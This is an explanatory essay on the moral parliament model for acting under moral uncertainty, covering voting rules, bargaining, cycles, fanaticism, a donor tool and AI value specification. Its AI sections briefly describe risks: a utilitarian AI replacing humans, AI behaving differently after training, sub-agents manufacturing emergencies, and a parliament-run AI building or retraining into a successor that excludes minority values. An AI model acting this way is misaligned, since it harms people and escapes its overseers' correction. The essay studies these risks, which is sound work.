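*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a paper on training artificial agents, starts from the principle that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, not on the scale of its scores, and notes that this leads naturally to voting. It then cites an unwelcome result, the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. With three or more options, a deterministic voting system must be a dictatorship if it respects unanimous preferences and never lets a third option affect how two others rank. Anyone designing a moral parliament therefore has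 to give up one of these conditions. Plurality voting lets a third option affect how two others rank, which is why three similar options could split the vote in the earlier example and let a minority win.

### The case for the model

Newberry and Ord defend the parliament largely by arguing that it avoids the objections to its rivals. Unlike My Favourite Theory, it does not depend on how one counts theories. Ninety utilitarian delegates who agree about a choice have the same influence whether they belong to one party or ten. Unlike My Favourite Option, it is somewhat sensitive to stakes, because delegates can settle for a lesser evil and can use their bargaining power on the decisions they care about most. Newberry and Ord are right to say only "somewhat", since delegates have nothing to bargain over when they face a single decision with two options.

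The parliament also needs no intertheoretic comparisons, because credence alone determines how many delegates a theory has. For the same reason, it resists fanaticism, since a theory cannot gain influence by assigning enormous stakes to every decision.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that shows the contrast with MEC. A firefighting robot has time for only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand one. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, which scores going left at −1 and going right at −2, and 1% in a duty-based theory, which scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted averages are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so under MEC the robot goes right. In a parliament, ninety-nine delegates would vote for left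 and the other would have nothing to trade.

Szabo and colleagues prove that MEC is as fanatical as a rule can be by their definition. They propose ranking options by their credence-weighted median score instead, and show that this rule is not fanatical at all. But a theory with more than half the credence always determines the median, so even 51% gives it complete control. The parliament has an advantage here, because in the example with fifty-one delegates for A and forty-nine for B, delegates who can make binding deals would agree on the compromise, while the median rule selects A.

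Newberry and Ord's last argument is that the model is easier to use than MEC. Most people can imagine delegates arguing, but few can put a number on how wrong something is according to Kant. They suggest that consulting an imagined parliament might bring people closer to the appropriate choice than calculating expected choiceworthiness, even if MEC is the better account of what makes a choice appropriate. Kira's case makes this harder to believe. If the people who wrote the rules can imagine a parliament choosing lentils when its delegates have more reason to choose linguine, other users will probably make similar mistakes, and may imagine the delegates agreeing with them.

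### The compromise argument

Newberry and Ord also use a diagram to make a positive argument. Option A is excellent on one theory and barely tolerable on another, and B is the reverse. They find it intuitive that neither option is acceptable, and that one that is fairly good on both theories would be more appropriate. MEC seldom selects such an option.

For example, suppose option A scores 10 on the first theory and 1 on the second, option B scores 1 and 10, and a compromise, C, scores 6 on both. If credence in the first theory is p, A's expected score is 1 + 9p and B's is 10 − 9p. If the two theories share a scale, MEC selects C only when p is between 4/9 and 5/9.

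If p is 70% and there is no deal, A gets seventy votes and B thirty. The first theory's delegates then expect 7.3 and the second's expect 3.7. The first theory's delegates would refuse to make C certain, since 6 is less than 7.3. But if all thirty B supporters and thirty of the A supporters vote for C, the delegates believe that C has a 60% chance of winning and A has 40%. The first theory's delegates then expect 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6, and the second's expect 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.0. Both groups gain, and C wins the actual count. MEC instead selects A, which averages 7.3 against 6 for C.

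So the parliament finds the compromise, but only by misleading the majority. The majority's delegates accepted a 60% chance of C and got C for certain, which they score below what they expected without a deal. At a credence of 80%, the minority loses out instead. Any deal between A and C that benefits both sides then gives C between 36% and 45% of the votes, so A wins outright. The second theory's delegates expected a score of at least 2.8 from such a deal, but they get 1. Bostrom introduced the pretended lottery to avoid the drawbacks of a random result, but in cases like these it also overrides the terms of the bargain.

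A defender of MEC can also reasonably object to the intuition. Moving from A to C loses 4 points on a theory with 70% credence and gains 5 on a theory with 30%. If the scores are comparable, that is a bad trade, and C may seem appealing because people doubt that they are.

Newberry and Ord also say that some parliaments could recommend options below the straight line joining A and B in their diagram, which MEC can never select. An option scoring 5 on both theories is one example. Under proportional chances voting, delegates who maximise expected value would not vote for this option, because splitting those votes equally between A and B would give each theory an expected score of 5.5. The claim must therefore rely on a different voting rule or on delegates who dislike risk. For example, if delegates valued each score by its square root, a certain 5 would be worth 2.24 and an even chance of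 10 or 1 only 2.08. But if a theory's scores already reflect its attitude to risk, as they do in standard decision theory, the square roots are the real scores, and the option lies above the line when plotted using them.

### Cycles and the scope of decisions

The objection that Newberry and Ord call a major theoretical defect comes from voting theory. For example, a person might divide their credence equally between three theories.

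| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The person should therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, depending on which pair is available. Someone who began with A would swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. If each swap cost a little, they would end up with A again and less money. My Favourite Option has the same defect.

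Considering more options together limits the damage but leads to a dilemma. If the parliament takes decisions one at a time, it can approve a series of choices that every theory considers worse than another available series. For example, suppose each of three proposals gives 1 point to two of three equally credible theories and takes 3 from the third, with a different theory losing each time. Every proposal passes by two to one, and each theory ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. If the delegates had considered the proposals together, they could have agreed to reject all three and finished on 0. A parliament that settled a whole life's decisions in one session would avoid this problem, but nobody could work out what it would decide. Jenny's two choices in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper raise the same difficulty for bargaining without votes.

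A commenter on Wei Dai's 2014 post had already described this dilemma and guessed that deciding everything at once was the better option. The commenter also noted that people change their minds about ethics, so a single lifelong decision would have to include plans for every way their credences might change.

The argument that led Gustafsson to give up My Favourite Theory makes this complication more serious. He shows that when credences are about to shift, My Favourite Option leads to the same bad plan, and so do versions of MEC that first rescale each theory's scores to the same range or variance. His diagnosis applies to any approach without intertheoretic comparisons. If two theories disagree about a choice between two options, we can then say only that one theory has more credence, so it is hard to see what a person could do except follow that theory. A parliament that meets after credences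 shift from 50–50 to 60–40 also follows the theory with more credence, by sixty votes to forty.

The person could escape by fixing a plan beforehand and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring new moral evidence and giving one's earlier credences a special authority they do not seem to deserve. So a lifelong decision would be questionable even if someone could make it. Newberry and Ord's common-sense answer leaves the parliament with the other side of the dilemma, because it is usable but can recommend a series of choices that no theory would defend.

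### The price of avoiding fanaticism

Newberry and Ord think that avoiding fanaticism almost requires allowing cycles. They rely on a result about uncertainty over facts by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, which he and Thomas later developed in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Suppose someone exchanges a certain gain for a 99% chance of a vastly larger one, then keeps making exchanges that each cut the chance by another 1% and vastly increase the gain. After a thousand exchanges, the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 23,000. Anyone who thinks each exchange is an improvement, and that "better than" is transitive, must prefer this long shot to the certain gain. Beckstead and Thomas call theories with this implication reckless. They call a theory timid if it implies that some exchange isn't an improvement, because following it means passing up an arbitrarily large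 gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to deny transitivity.

Recklessness corresponds to fanaticism, so a rule for moral uncertainty that avoids fanaticism should be either timid or intransitive. Newberry and Ord suggest that philosophers look into timid approaches. The median rule that Szabo and colleagues propose appears to be timid. It gives each option a single number, so it cannot produce cycles, but it ignores any gain under one theory, however large, when another theory has more than half the credence. It also assumes that theories share a scale, which the parliamentary model does not.

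Newberry and Ord's final objection is to the parliamentary analogy. MEC borrows from expected utility theory, which most decision theorists accept as the right way to handle uncertainty about facts. Political theory has no equivalent, since real parliaments differ in almost every respect and nobody has shown which design is best. Specifying the moral parliament completely may therefore be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. Newberry and Ord consider this a challenge, not a refutation. Some of the difficulty disappears because the delegates are imaginary, so they would stipulate that the delegates vote honestly, much as a participant in the 2014 thread had proposed.

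## Applications to charitable giving and AI values

The design of a moral parliament can determine where a donor's money goes. In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities released an online Moral Parliament Tool that lets donors try several voting and bargaining rules on the same delegates.

### The Moral Parliament Tool

A user of the tool first chooses some worldviews. Each worldview consists of an attitude to risk and a set of numbers from 0 to 1 for how much different things matter: humans and various animals, people alive now and people who will exist later, creating good things and preventing bad ones, and pleasure, flourishing and justice. The Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and to justice, and none to other animals or to pleasure and pain.

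The tool comes with 19 hypothetical projects, each described by its own set of numbers. These include the share of the project's benefits that goes to each kind of beneficiary, the chance that it fails or backfires, and its scale, which is how much good it would do if it succeeded and all its effects counted in full. The tool combines these with the numbers for each worldview to score every project on that worldview. If scores depended only on scale and beneficiaries, a project with a scale of 100 that gave 90% of its benefits to humans and 10% to birds and mammals would score 90 on a humans-only worldview and 95 on one that counted those animals at half weight. The user then gives each worldview seats in proportion to their credence in it and picks a rule for dividing the money.

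In one example, Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. In a 2019 survey of the movement, 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other views that judge acts by their consequences, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with duty-based ethics. Rethink Priorities therefore gave two thirds of the seats to utilitarian worldviews, and a quarter of those seats to versions that count only the relief of suffering. The delegates divided money among nine projects, three each for global health and development, animal welfare and global catastrophes.

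| Rule | What the parliament funds |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Projects against global catastrophes |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Something in every area, but little for standard global health projects |
| Nash bargaining | A wide spread of projects |
| Moral marketplace (each worldview spends its own share) | Much the same spread as Nash bargaining |

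A donor with the same credences could therefore give mainly to shrimp or a little to everything, depending on the rule they chose. Rethink Priorities concludes that people who are uncertain about morality will also be uncertain about how to handle that uncertainty. A second parliament to choose between the rules would not help much, since it would need a rule too. None of the six rules is proportional chances voting, so the comparison does not test the version that Newberry and Ord recommend.

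The results also depend on factual assumptions. The Cassandra Fund, an imaginary project that raises public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, has a scale more than a thousand times that of the tuberculosis project. Even so, it does badly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting in a parliament with equal seats for every worldview. If its scale is ten times larger, it does well under MEC and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. The Nash bargaining result changes because the larger scale alters how the project compares with the others, whereas changing only a worldview's units would have no effect.

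The researchers found it hard to agree on the numbers, and they warn that some worldviews may not suit this treatment. Defenders of duty-based ethics may care about which acts are permissible rather than how much value those acts produce, and might behave differently from utilitarians in a parliament. This is a serious limitation, because a Kantian delegate who ranks charities by how much justice they produce is already partly judging acts by their consequences.

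Rethink Priorities later let users load new worldviews and projects from a spreadsheet, and built parliaments for narrower questions such as how to divide money between chickens, fish, shrimp and insects. A group of donors can reasonably assign seats by how many people hold each view. Bostrom's proposal assigns them by the probability that each theory is true, which is different from its popularity. Proposals for AI systems often conflate the two.

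### Giving an AI more than one theory

Value specification means deciding and stating what goals or values an AI system should act on. The machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks proposed an "automated moral parliament" for this purpose in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) and developed the idea in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The AI would simulate delegates who deliberate, negotiate and vote, then follow the result.

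Hendrycks's main reason is that a powerful AI following any single moral theory could be dangerous. A utilitarian AI might conclude that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with digital minds that produce more pleasure. A Kantian AI would not kill people or lie to them, but it might do little to help them live well. People also disagree about which theory is right. Even if everyone agreed, Hendrycks would not want to build the answer permanently into AI systems, since an AI built that way in the 1960s would have preserved the prejudices of the time.

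The 2022 paper lists further benefits. A parliament is less likely to leave out something morally important, and an AI would find it harder to exploit the flaws of several theories at once than those of one. An unsure delegate could ask humans for help. The parliament might also be faster than a person at restraining another AI that was out of control.

In Hendrycks's example, people give utilitarianism a 40% chance of being correct, and Kantian ethics and virtue ethics 30% each. The utilitarian delegates want to replace humanity, and the Kantian delegates firmly oppose this. They make a deal in which humans survive and the AI maximises their wellbeing. Hendrycks thinks this could satisfy both sides because they care about different things.

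Whether the delegates would make this deal depends on how much the utilitarians want the replacement. Suppose the utilitarians score replacement at 100, keeping humans and making them happy at 10, and leaving humans alone at 0. The Kantians are indifferent between making humans happy and leaving them alone, so they can offer to vote for happy humans in return for some utilitarian votes. Under Bostrom's pretended lottery, the utilitarians gain 3 points from the thirty Kantian votes and lose 0.9 for each of their own votes they move from replacement to happy humans. They would therefore move three votes at most. If the virtue ethics delegates vote for a plan of their own, replacement wins with 37 votes to 33 and 30. If the utilitarians scored happy humans at 80 instead, all forty would gladly switch. The example therefore works only if the utilitarian delegates do not care too much about replacement,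 the outcome that made a utilitarian AI seem dangerous.

Hendrycks thinks a parliament would probably make catastrophes less likely, but he does not claim that it would guarantee good behaviour. He recommends it only alongside other safety measures, partly because an AI may behave well during training and differently afterwards, whatever objective its designers give it.

Delegates in a parliament can also represent possible versions of a person instead of moral theories. In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But someone might reach different values depending on which arguments they heard first. A parliament of extrapolated selves would give each possible version of the person seats in proportion to its probability and let the versions bargain. The delegates could judge the options themselves, so nobody would have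 to write down how wrong lying is according to Kant. Someone would still have to decide which changes count as improvements, since a person's values can change through careful reading or clever advertising. The seats would also reflect how likely the person is to arrive at a view, rather than how likely the view is to be true.

### Nash voting and variance voting

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained agents that act on several moral theories at once. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the single reward with a separate choiceworthiness score for each theory and tried two ways of combining the scores.

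In the method they call Nash voting, a separate sub-agent votes for each theory and starts with the same voting budget as the others.

1. At every step, each sub-agent casts votes of any size for or against each available action.
2. The agent multiplies the votes by the credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total.
3. Each sub-agent pays for its votes out of its budget, according to their size.
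4. A sub-agent that tries to overspend has its votes scaled down to what it has left, and then has no votes until the episode ends.

The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which no sub-agent can do better by changing only its own votes. The method has no binding deals or pretended lottery, so it is not the Nash bargaining solution.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested the agents on small grid versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent reaches a switch and diverts it towards one bystander. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the duty-based theory counts only harm the agent causes and so favours doing nothing.

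In a trolley problem with a very large number of people on the track, even a modest credence in utilitarianism seems enough to justify using the switch. Under Nash voting, however, the theory with more credence won no matter how many people were on the track. Each sub-agent had only one decision to influence, so it used its whole budget whether it cared a lot or a little. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, without knowing how many people the second would involve, the sub-agents saved some of their budget if little was at stake in the first, so the result depended partly on the stakes. One-off decisions cause the same problem in Bostrom's parliament.

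The other failure appeared when the agent had three options.

| | Push a large man onto the track | Divert the trolley towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Duty-based theory | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is an obvious compromise when credences are close, but Nash voting never selected it, apart from minor artefacts. The sub-agent with more credence could always secure its preferred option. Compromises sometimes appeared when Ecoffet and Lehman trained the sub-agents without telling them which theory they were facing, because this made tactical voting harder.

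Bostrom's pretended lottery would have helped here. Suppose X is 10 and credence in utilitarianism is 51%. If both sides vote for their favourites, the utilitarian delegates expect −0.51 − 4.9 = −5.41 and the others expect 0.51 × −4 = −2.04. Diverting the trolley scores −2 for the utilitarians and −1 for the others, so both sides would agree to it. They would also agree at any other credence in utilitarianism between 25% and 89%.

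Ecoffet and Lehman's own remedy, variance voting, does not let the sub-agents choose their votes. The agent works them out from each theory's scores and selects the action with the highest total:

Σ pᵢ × (Qᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

Here p is the credence in a theory, and Q(a) is the total choiceworthiness the theory assigns to taking action a and what follows. μ is the theory's average score for the available actions, and σ² is the variance of its scores, averaged over the situations the agent can encounter. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero when a theory always gives every available action the same score. Dividing by the spread prevents a theory from having more influence just because its scores are larger numbers.

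With X at 10 and the choice treated as a single decision, variance voting selects the compromise whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between about 23% and 88%, almost the same range as under the pretended lottery. In the two-option problem, the credence utilitarianism needed fell as X rose.

This sensitivity to stakes comes from averaging the variance over different situations. If the agent only ever faced one choice between two options, dividing each theory's scores by their spread would put its preferred option at +1 and the other at −1, and the theory with more credence would win regardless of X. Suppose instead that X is equally likely to be 2 or 10. The utilitarian scores have an average variance of 10.25, and the agent uses the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 86% when X is 2, or above 42% when X is 10. So variance voting also needs other decisions to compare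 with, and someone has to choose which ones to include.

Its worst failure came when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the duty-based one. Neither theory favours this action, but it increases the spread of the utilitarian scores so much that the utilitarian preference for the switch counts for less. With X at 10 in a single decision, the credence in the utilitarian theory needed to use the switch rises from 50% to 77%. The doomsday action did not affect Nash voting. The cruel migraine study in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's grant-making example changed the result of a bargain in a similar way. Removing the doomsday action beforehand would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman did not see how to extend that solution to harder ones.

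Ecoffet and Lehman do not recommend either method over the other. Nash voting was often unstable in training, and they suggest, without having tested it, that a sub-agent might create emergencies to make its rivals use up their budgets. That would be a form of the threats Bostrom wanted to rule out. They also describe how to train an agent under many different credences, so that its designers can change the credences later without retraining it.

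### Credences that change with the situation

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a theory's weight should depend on the situation, and even on the action. In their example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded hospital can save either a patient in one room or scarce insulin in another. The robot has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a duty-based theory. Its small computer cannot reliably predict how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil multiply utilitarianism's weight by 0.1 when the robot assesses the room with the insulin. After rescaling, utilitarianism has a weight of 13% for that room and still 60% for the patient's room.

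The robot goes to the patient. But with the scores Szabo and Modgil use, it would have done so without any adjustment, since the raw averages are 0.6 for the insulin and 1.2 for the patient.

The adjustment matters more in another version, where both theories rank the left-hand room higher. The left and right rooms score 1 and 0 under one theory, and 4 and 3 under the other. Because the theories' weights differ between the rooms, the left averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and the right about 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.6. The robot therefore goes right, even though both theories rank the left higher. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and do not think it is a problem.

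A slow computer gives the robot a reason to distrust its prediction about the blockade, but not to think utilitarianism less likely to be true. The robot could account for an unreliable prediction when scoring the options under utilitarianism, as people do with other uncertain facts, and leave its credences in the moral theories unchanged. If all the delegates in a moral parliament preferred the left-hand room, they would vote for it.

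### The successor problem

All these methods assume that the agent keeps the same set of theories. But an AI run by a parliament might be able to build a more capable successor. A majority of delegates could then vote for a successor that represents only their own value systems, and the other delegates would permanently lose their influence. Participants in the 2014 LessWrong thread could not find a voting rule that prevents this.

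The pretended lottery protects minorities only weakly. For example, three value systems might each hold a third of the seats and be choosing a successor that will divide 10 units of resources equally among the systems it represents. Under ordinary majority rule, two groups would exclude the third and get 5 units each instead of 3⅓. If they believe in the lottery, they think a successor that excludes the third group has only a two-thirds chance of winning, so they expect 3⅓ units either way. Any small advantage in serving fewer value systems would then lead them to exclude the third group, and they would win the actual count by two to one. The three groups have a reason to stay together if they care about different things and can all gain by trading.

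Designers could instead forbid successors that leave anyone out. They would then have to define "successor", and an AI might still exclude a minority by retraining itself or handing its decisions to another program. The excluded minority could not correct a mistake in the definition later, because it would no longer have any votes.

### Language models as delegates

Ecoffet and Lehman had to assign a number to every outcome. A language model can instead argue for a theory in ordinary words, which would make it much easier to apply the parliamentary model to real decisions. But the results would be of little use if the simulated delegates misrepresented their theories.

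Some models have trouble applying even one theory consistently. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small open models to answer questions about moral scenarios from a duty-based, utilitarian or virtue-ethics standpoint. They asked three variations of each question, translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the theory and scenario. The variations raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differences between answers may have been reasonable. The models were also far weaker than the best ones available in 2026.

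In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several older models rate more than 42,000 everyday dilemmas under five moral theories, and measured how well each model agreed with the group's combined judgement. Agreement varied widely between models. On duty-based ethics, GPT-4o mini scored about 79 out of 100 and Llama 2 13B about 38. The scores measure agreement rather than accuracy, since all the models could make the same errors about duty-based ethics.

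A designer might ask one model to play every delegate. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a related prompt which, for unusual cases with at least moderate stakes, instructs a model to work out what rational bargainers would agree to. A model playing every delegate may take a side without mentioning it. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) tested five small and mid-sized models on eight pairs of opposed roles with equal authority, including a utilitarian and a defender of duty-based ethics. Across all eight pairs, the models followed one role and dropped the other in 45% of their answers. Even among answers that looked like compromises, 35% leaned to one side. The models identified the roles as incompatible in 72% of cases when asked directly, but in only 22% while doing a task. Prompts that addressed the two roles separately led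 to more answers that kept them apart, which is a reason to give each delegate its own prompt or its own copy of the model.

Separate delegates may still influence one another. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had two or three copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas for six rounds. For all six models they tested, the groups were more willing than a single copy to accept directly harming one person to help many, although for GPT-4.1 the difference was clear only in groups of three. The researchers did not assign the copies moral theories, and they note that assigned positions might weaken or strengthen the effect. If the effect persisted among delegates with assigned theories, a parliament of language models would give utilitarianism more influence than its share of the seats.

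Models also revise their verdicts when they debate different models. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated 1,000 personal dilemmas from an online forum. Depending on the pair, the models agreed at once on 53% to 66% of the dilemmas. They agreed on another 25% to 39% in later rounds, after at least one model revised its verdict.

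In a moral parliament, that kind of agreement could be a fault. A Kantian delegate may vote for a compromise that involves a lie in exchange for a concession, but should still report that lying is wrong. If the discussion persuades the delegate that the lie is acceptable, Kantian ethics is less well represented and the delegate has gained nothing in return. Researchers could check for this by asking each delegate to score the options privately before and after the debate. The votes may change, but the scores should stay the same unless the delegate has learned something about the facts or about what its theory implies.
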